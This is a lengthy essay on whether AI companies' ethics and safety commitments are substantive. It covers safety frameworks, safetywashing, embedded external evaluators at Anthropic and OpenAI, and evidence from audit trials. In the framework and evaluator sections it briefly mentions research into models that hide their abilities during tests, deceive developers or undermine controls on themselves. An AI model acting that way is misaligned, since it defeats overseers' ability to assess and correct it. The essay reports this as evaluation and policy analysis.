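A safety framework is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". X is a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Y is a set of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights. The company tests each new model for X, and if it finds X before Y is ready, it is supposed to hold the model back.

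Such a promise can affect what a company does. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its framework required. But days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those safeguards so that it no longer covered theft of the model's weights by sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that handle them.

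Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its original framework had committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic instead promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review of some reports.

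OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and said it would deal with that risk through its usage rules. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The revision added several topics for research, including models that hide their abilities during tests.

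Google DeepMind mostly added to its safety framework in 2025. In February it recommended security levels for different capabilities and began to address models that might deceive their developers. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under the framework, however, Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them.

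All three companies have therefore made their promises depend partly on their competitors. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence without making the world safer. But if each company may relax when another does, one careless release could give all of them an excuse. (Laws in California and the EU now make parts of these frameworks binding.)

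### From ethics to safety

The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, and OpenAI's public language has a similar emphasis. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025. The researchers counted key terms by year and read the articles that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

Only 16 of the articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the peak year, OpenAI's articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The article that mentioned ethics most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

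Word counts are weak evidence about behaviour, because a company can treat artists or workers fairly without calling it ethics. But they matter when judging ethics washing against a company's own public claims. A company that talks about safety and rarely about justice has promised less about justice, so critics who want to hold it to its promises have to look mainly at safety.

Critics call the safety version of this problem safetywashing. The term can mean any exaggerated claim about safety, but Ren and colleagues gave it a more precise meaning in *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general capability, then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. For many safety benchmarks, the two were closely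 correlated.

Suppose a benchmark asks models to identify false medical claims. A company's new model gets 80% right, up from 60% for its old one, and the company announces that it has made its AI safer. If the new model has improved just as much at history and physics, it may simply know more. Users still benefit from the better answers, but the company would have got the same result without doing any safety work. Some benchmarks avoid this problem, such as tests that penalise knowledge useful for making weapons. More capable models tend to do worse on these, so a company has to work deliberately to improve the result.

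### METR inside Anthropic

Outside testers used to see mainly models that were close to release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged for outsiders to test areas including deception, cyberattacks and laboratory planning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff. A tester given only the finished model cannot check this.

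Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace and kept the right to require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto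 their conclusions.

METR's first assessment under these terms concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

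Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and might help its competitors build AI faster. That reason is plausible, and it was bound to apply to much of the evidence because METR was studying the acceleration of AI development. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important things it could not discuss. Readers of PwC's reports on Facebook had no comparable guide to what had been redacted.

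METR also checked one of the conditions in Anthropic's safety commitments, an early warning threshold for AI that can automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

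*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

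The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure the company was. A conditional promise means little if the company can avoid the condition by rounding its estimate. Outsiders learned what was left out because METR had read the private version and was free to describe it. This is good evidence that METR's access was useful, but it published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it concerned.

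### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made its own pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for models that scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' inner workings.

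The published terms vary a good deal, as the three arrangements with the most detail show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six staff; eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Described as employee-like | Agreed areas and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
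| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning. It acknowledges that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce isn't taking payment. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it more awkward for OpenAI to refuse a reasonable request.

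The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Apollo argues that companies should embed evaluators because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. If Transluce finds such a problem in an unreleased model, it can tell OpenAI, and the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI will get an unredacted report, but the public may not find out.

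Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project covering training, testing and internal use. Apollo's staff will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

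Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

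Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to embed them, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since the company has so far delivered less than it advertised, though the assessments may still prove valuable.

OpenAI had set out its principles for good assessment in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them was to give a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often work this way, because publishing a flaw early can help attackers. The delay makes less sense for a finding such as "the company does not monitor half of its internal use", where it mainly protects the company from embarrassment.

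### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI announced the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

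The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. A company needs rules about what employees can share with an evaluator, and someone who works on safety can break them. A company can also enforce such rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble. It would help to know whether OpenAI treated similar breaches by other employees the same way.

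The dismissals could make the assessors' work harder even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who notices something worrying now has to decide whether telling an assessor is part of the job or could get them fired. Clear written permission to answer assessors' questions, with protection from dismissal for doing so in good faith, would reduce that fear much more than a statement that the company welcomes dissent.

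### The White House accord

OpenAI presented the four agreements as part of what it had promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. The commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators.

On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

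The deadline improves on the 2023 commitments because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. Facebook's experience suggests that the standards matter more than the hiring, since PwC was in place on time but tested Facebook against criteria that Facebook had written. If the January standards are vague, the new auditors may have to rely on the companies' own criteria too. The accord is also voluntary, and a company that chooses a weak auditor would probably face only criticism.

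### Anthropic's delay as a costly action

Slowing down costs a company of this size more than an auditor's small fee, so it is a better test of how much the company will give up for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company needed the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

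*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' capabilities to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

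The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The figure is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If its researchers find better training methods in December, the model they start in January can use them, which recovers some of the lost time.

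The six weeks is how long one training run has to wait, and is a rough guide to what Anthropic is giving up. The two to three days is a forecast of how much time the world gains. A delay can therefore be a real sacrifice for a company while doing little to slow the technology. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect and align this particular model, and the forecast doesn't measure whether the delay will achieve that.

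The size of the sacrifice is also unclear. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the pause was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was making several sacrifices, including moving the researchers. A third expected someone to blow the whistle if the delay were fake.

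An evaluator with access similar to an employee's could largely settle whether the delay was a real sacrifice by looking at the company's plans from October. It was if the plans show a run booked for November on computers that were then used for safety work. If they show that the run was never going to start before January, the company gave up little by announcing a delay.

Anthropic announced a second measure that got less attention but might achieve more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first,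 which the group estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model delays automation more than a longer wait for one model.

### Substance or cover

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such arrangements are cover. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also considers METR too small for the task and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has since taken on work inside OpenAI, which will stretch its staff further.

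The comparison with banks has a similar weakness. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because a government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR can only publish its findings. Karpf also observed in September that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. The debut went ahead in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay.

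METR's conduct partly eases the worry about independence. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed, both of which a captured evaluator would have had strong reason to avoid. Its earlier work also seems to have changed what Anthropic tells the public. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the company's February risk report, and the second accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text (METR, 2026). But this influence was over a document, and there is no public example yet of METR's advice stopping or changing a model.

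Amodei argues that voluntary steps spread, in what he calls a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing one way this happens. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in.

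Embedded evaluators are a fair test of the race-to-the-top theory. OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks, although the attack on Hugging Face had also put it under pressure. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's words and then offered evaluators less access. A race to the top works poorly if a competitor can get most of the credit for a weaker version.

Metzinger accused companies of using ethics to hold off regulation, but Amodei has asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and would let the government block dangerous models before release or even before training. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company can support a law because it expects to comply more easily than its competitors, and it risks little by asking for one until the law is close to passing. Still, a company that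 wanted evaluators only as a substitute for regulation would be unlikely to ask for a law that made them compulsory and let the government overrule the company.

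## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases range from unpaid advice to federal orders. Five questions help compare them: who decides what the intervention covers, who funds or staffs it, who can reject a product, what the public sees, and what happens after a failure.

| Case | Who sets the scope | Who pays or supplies the people | Who can say no | What the public sees | What follows a failure |
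|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards at Google and Axon | The company, though Axon's board chose which use of the drone to study | The company recruits the members | The company's executives | Reports from Axon's board; nothing from Google's | Members resign or the company closes the board |
| European expert group | The Commission sets the task; members negotiate the text | The Commission recruits the members, half of them from industry | Nobody under the guidelines; lawmakers later banned some uses | The guidelines, but little about how they changed | Nothing under the guidelines; fines under the AI Act |
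| In-house ethics staff | Managers, and product teams that choose whether to ask | The company | Executives and product managers; at a few companies, a committee | Very little, apart from leaks and interviews | The product ships; staff can appeal, leave or go public |
| Google's workshops | Facilitators and the team | Google | The team, within limits its managers set | Research papers without data on outcomes | The team shelves its objectives |
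| Facebook's privacy programme | Facebook at first; outside principles under the 2020 order | Facebook | Facebook; the FTC can seek penalties | Redacted reports | A $5 billion penalty and a stricter order |
| New York's bias audits | The city sets the statistics; employers judge whether the law covers them | Employers and vendors | Nobody, because no result counts as failing | A summary, if the employer posts one | Fines for a missing audit, none for a bad result |
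| Frontier AI companies | The company writes its framework and agrees the evaluators' access | The company, though METR and Transluce work unpaid | The company | Frameworks and evaluators' reports, some redacted | Mostly criticism; the company can revise its promise |

The cases are most alike in that, with few exceptions, the people who make the final decision want the product to ship. The cases differ most in what follows a failure, since only those where a law applied involve fines. But fines don't reliably show whether anything improved. Axon paused its drone without being fined, while Facebook paid $5 billion and its next assessor still found gaps.

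Interventions did change some decisions. Axon left face recognition off its cameras in 2019, Facebook changed how it used phone numbers, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. But each company could make its change and still sell its main product.

### Six mechanisms

Axon's drone is the clearest case of advisers lacking power, because the company announced it over its ethics board's objections. The chief executive may well have believed that the drone could save lives, and advice to wait is especially easy to ignore for someone who sincerely believes that waiting will lead to deaths.

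In New York, employers subject to the audit law decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and they can wrongly conclude in good faith that it does not. A recruiter might honestly believe that she treats a tool's score as one factor among many, even though she has never hired anyone with a low score. The European expert group had a related problem, because companies helped decide what its guidelines for companies would rule out.

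PwC gave assurance about Facebook's own assertions, so it could do this honestly and still miss the harm. Meta's automated reviews have a similar weakness.

Ethics staff depend on the companies they criticise, and this affects them long before anyone threatens to fire them. To be heard, they learn to describe harms as business problems, as Microsoft's ethics team did when it warned about bad publicity. This is sensible for each employee, but if everyone does it for years, the company may rarely hear any other kind of objection.

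Google's workshops best illustrate how a team can reduce a concern to what it can track. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* cites interview research that found ethics owners turn responsibility into process management. The people doing this usually mean well, since they want the concern to stay in the team's plans.

Frontier AI companies can rewrite their own promises. A reasonable person could accept Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause. But a promise is most useful when the company has a lot to lose by keeping it, and that is also when the company will find arguments for changing it most persuasive.

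All six mechanisms would persist even if everyone in the industry were honest, although bad faith does occur, as the New Mexico verdict against Meta shows. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes a similar point about ethical principles. The people who write a company's principles may report their own intentions honestly, yet the principles may still not be a reliable guide to what the company will do.

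### Why cheap gestures persist

It is not obvious why anyone rewards gestures that can be this uninformative. Economists study such problems with signalling models, which go back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the standard version, education can show employers that a worker is productive even if it teaches nothing useful, because less productive workers find it harder to get.

Suppose there are two kinds of firm. Serious firms act on their ethical claims and unserious ones don't, but outsiders can't tell which is which. Any firm that makes a certain gesture, such as announcing an ethics board, gains a benefit *B* in trust, sales or job applicants. The gesture costs a serious firm *S* and an unserious firm *U*. It separates the two only if

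*S* < *B* < *U*.

If *B* is below *S*, serious firms won't make the gesture. If *B* is above *U*, unserious firms will make it too, and outsiders will learn nothing from it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The benefit is 10, and announcing a board costs any firm 1. An unserious firm also risks a penalty of 30 if somebody catches it making a false claim. If the chance of that is *p*, its expected cost is 1 + 30*p*, and faking pays as long as this is less than 10:

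1 + 30*p* < 10, so *p* < 0.3.

The unserious firm therefore gains by faking unless the chance of detection exceeds 30%. At a 10% chance, it expects to lose 4 and gain 10, so it announces a board just as the serious firm does.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit and penalty. If the benefit doubles to 20, the detection rate has to exceed 63%. If the penalty is only 5, a firm gains by faking even when every false claim is caught. The example also assumes that a firm keeps the benefit after being caught. If it loses the benefit as well, the threshold falls to 22.5%.

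Real firms' chances of being caught are unknown, but New York's experience suggests that they depend on how thoroughly anyone checks. The state Comptroller's staff found far more potential violations than the city's agency had found at the same companies. Vague claims also lower the risk because they are hard to prove false. Elsayed (2026) similarly argues in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* that companies exaggerate their use of AI by exploiting technical claims that outsiders struggle to verify.

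If enough unserious firms have ethics boards, the public may eventually stop believing in them, and the boards would then no longer benefit firms. Rosenstock gives several reasons why this can take a long time. Trusting people is often sensible as long as most of them are honest, and someone who buys an underweight bag of rice will usually blame the shop rather than stop trusting the kilogram as a measure. Stretching the meaning of a vague word slightly is also easier to get away with than telling a plain lie. AI companies know far more about their products than anyone else, and they can gain credibility by making claims through universities or governments.

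A gesture can also persist after it has stopped impressing anyone. When every large company has a page of AI principles, having one proves little, but a company without one looks careless, like Meyer and Rowan's building without a No Smoking sign. The page then mostly helps the company avoid suspicion, which may be enough reason to keep it at a cost of 1.

#### Costs that differ between firms

A gesture can distinguish serious firms from unserious ones only if it costs the unserious ones more. If announcing a board cost every firm 12, none would do it for a benefit of 10. Suppose instead that a firm could get the same benefit by giving outside reviewers the right to delay its products. A serious firm that already fixes most problems might lose 4 from delays, while a careless one might lose 15. Only the serious firm would agree, even if nobody ever investigated either.

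Rosenstock compares the signals of two animals. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which a slow gazelle can't do convincingly. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have them too. A page of principles is more like the frog's colouring, while a veto that outsiders have used is more like the jump, because it is hard to have such a veto without the behaviour it is supposed to indicate.

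*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, distinguishes two familiar ways to make a signal costly. A sender can sink costs by incurring them at the start, or tie its hands by making a commitment that is costly only if broken. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI and counts public commitments to test models as tying hands.

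Safety frameworks bind a company rather loosely, because it can revise a commitment before breaking it, and the main consequence is criticism. Anthropic's six-week training delay is harder to reverse, because the company can't recover the lost time. Such a delay is easier to accept for a company that wants time for security and alignment work than for one that doesn't care about that work. The delay could therefore be evidence that Anthropic cares about it, if Anthropic really had planned to start training in November.

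Even a good signal can become less reliable once people reward it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. An impact ratio can be a useful sign of how a hiring tool treats people. But when a law requires the ratio itself, an auditor can produce one by assigning random scores to invented applicants.

#### An experiment on false claims

The penalty in the model could come from customers, and one experiment gives some indication of how they react. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In every version, the customer later fell ill and got less cover than expected, then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate that cover. Participants rated the company on a seven-point scale.

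Companies that had falsely denied using AI scored 2.12 on average, against 3.39 for those that had truthfully denied it. Companies that had falsely claimed to use AI scored 2.44, not clearly different from the 2.49 for those that had truthfully claimed to. The pattern was the same for questions about renewing the policy.

So customers may punish some kinds of washing and barely react to others. But the evidence on ethics washing is only indirect, because the claims were about using AI, and people might be much angrier at a company that lied about protecting children. Everyone in the experiment also learned the truth, whereas the main difficulty with ethics claims is finding it out. Part of the gap for false denials may reflect dislike of AI rather than of lying, since an insurer that used AI openly scored only 2.49.

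### Assigned responsibility and training

The best evidence on which internal structures change outcomes comes from an older field, corporate diversity programmes. Companies had spent decades adopting these programmes to bring more women and black employees into management, often partly to protect themselves in court. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) checked whether the programmes worked, using the yearly workforce reports that 708 private workplaces filed with the US government between 1971 and 2002 and a survey of when each workplace adopted each programme.

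They then estimated how the odds of a manager belonging to a given group changed after a workplace adopted a programme, compared with not having one. A dash marks results too uncertain to count as a change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
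| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

The programmes in the first three rows make a particular person or group responsible for progress. Training and evaluations, which try to change individual managers' behaviour, did much worse. Training had somewhat better results in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility, though the improvement was clear only for white women. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces had adopted diversity training and fewer than 20% had a diversity committee, although a committee needed no extra staff or expensive consultants.

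Outside scrutiny also mattered. Signing a government contract made an employer subject to affirmative action rules but did not by itself increase diversity in management. When federal officials reviewed an employer's compliance, however, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. The odds rose for all three groups after discrimination lawsuits. This fits the signalling model fairly well, since the expected penalty for ignoring a rule is small if nobody checks compliance.

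The effects were modest in absolute terms. A typical workplace that set up a diversity committee went from having 1.4% black women among its managers to 1.8%. The figures include the lowest ranks of management, so they don't show whether anyone reached senior management. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time and got similar results when they included only workplaces that adopted a given programme. But the programmes were not assigned at random, and employers that set up committees may have been changing in other ways too.

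The findings need to be applied to technology ethics with care, because a company can count its managers but has no similar count of harms avoided. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt Meta's and Microsoft's explanation that responsibility for ethics had moved into the product teams. Kalev and colleagues argue that a goal is more likely to be neglected in favor of production targets when everyone shares responsibility for it and no one has it as their main job. Nadine, the Ethics Owner who followed up on her team's workshops in the European city government, is a small example of making a particular person responsible.

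Google's workshops resemble training in that they try to change how people think, but they also produce written commitments. The study by Kalev and colleagues is a reason to ask who is accountable for those commitments afterwards. Many ethics teams had assigned responsibility and still struggled, perhaps because they lacked authority. Kalev and colleagues credit structures that combine accountability, authority and expertise, whereas the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly had the expertise but no right to insist on changes.

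### Whether talk can grow into practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that gaps between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do are not necessarily bad, because ambitious talk can stimulate improvement. They use "aspirational talk" to mean an organisation's descriptions of itself that its current practices can't yet live up to.

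Their later paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021), explains how this might work. A public statement creates expectations among employees and outsiders, who can then demand that the company act on it. Managers often keep the wording vague to gather support without committing to anything specific, but they can't control how others use their words. For example, the oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired many parodies and increased pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels.

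The evidence for this is thin. Koep (2018), in *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*, noted that earlier work on the idea had been purely conceptual. She interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. One executive described public statements as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing. People who write such statements for a living probably think well of them, but they are also well placed to see what happens inside the company afterwards.

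The cases offer some support for the view that a public commitment can have effects even when nothing enforces it. The European city published its manifesto years before any team had a practical way to use it, but the manifesto eventually led to workshops and tasks on a backlog. The EU's guidelines were voluntary, but their phrase "trustworthy AI" later appeared in a binding law. OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access", which gave critics a standard for judging the weaker terms that followed.

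OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team did not become practice, although it was specific and a team existed to carry it out. The team depended on the company for computing power that it reportedly never received.

Google's pledge not to develop AI weapons is harder to classify. It lasted from 2018 to 2025 and may have affected what the company worked on in those years, so it was not necessarily empty. But it never became so established that Google could not abandon it.

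The theory is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a company needs more time. But *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) does describe how the process can go wrong. When managers keep repeating rhetoric that mainly persuades themselves, their employees begin to scrutinize them, and the resulting tensions lead people to disengage. On this view, the employees' reaction is an early sign of whether the process is working. A company whose staff quote its principles in arguments about products is probably doing better than one whose staff have stopped mentioning them.

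## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Each of the main proposed remedies targets a different weakness in ethics interventions. Independent auditors depend less on the companies they examine. Access rights and fixed standards stop a company from choosing what an audit covers. Disclosure laws make it harder to rewrite a safety promise quietly, penalties discourage false claims, and the right to veto launches gives ethics staff some power. The strongest evidence is for independent auditors and comes from a trial at factories in India. The laws on frontier AI are too new to have much of a track record, and there is little evidence for internal vetoes.

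### Independent auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit. The plants originally chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and a plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when a proper one would typically have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

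Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
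- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and engineers checked some of their readings too. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the legal limit for airborne particles, but standard audits caught only 7%.

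Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

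The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came mostly from plants that had been far above them. This probably reflects how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected a serious penalty.

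Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so their results don't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor that wants plants to rehire it has a reason to be lenient.

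Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the trial. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software now assigns the auditors, so plants can't choose a lenient one.

Even this system could become a ritual. Plants in the trial knew their audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. If the regulator kept assigning auditors at random but stopped checking their readings, the auditors would still look independent but would have much less reason to measure carefully.

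### How far the trial carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial is most relevant to audits whose measurements a second person can repeat. New York's bias audits fit that description fairly well. The city could assign auditors, charge employers a fixed fee, and have another team recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original hiring records. That would catch an auditor who had picked flattering data. But even an accurate audit would give employers less reason to act than Gujarat's plants had, because Local Law 144 has no penalty for a bad result.

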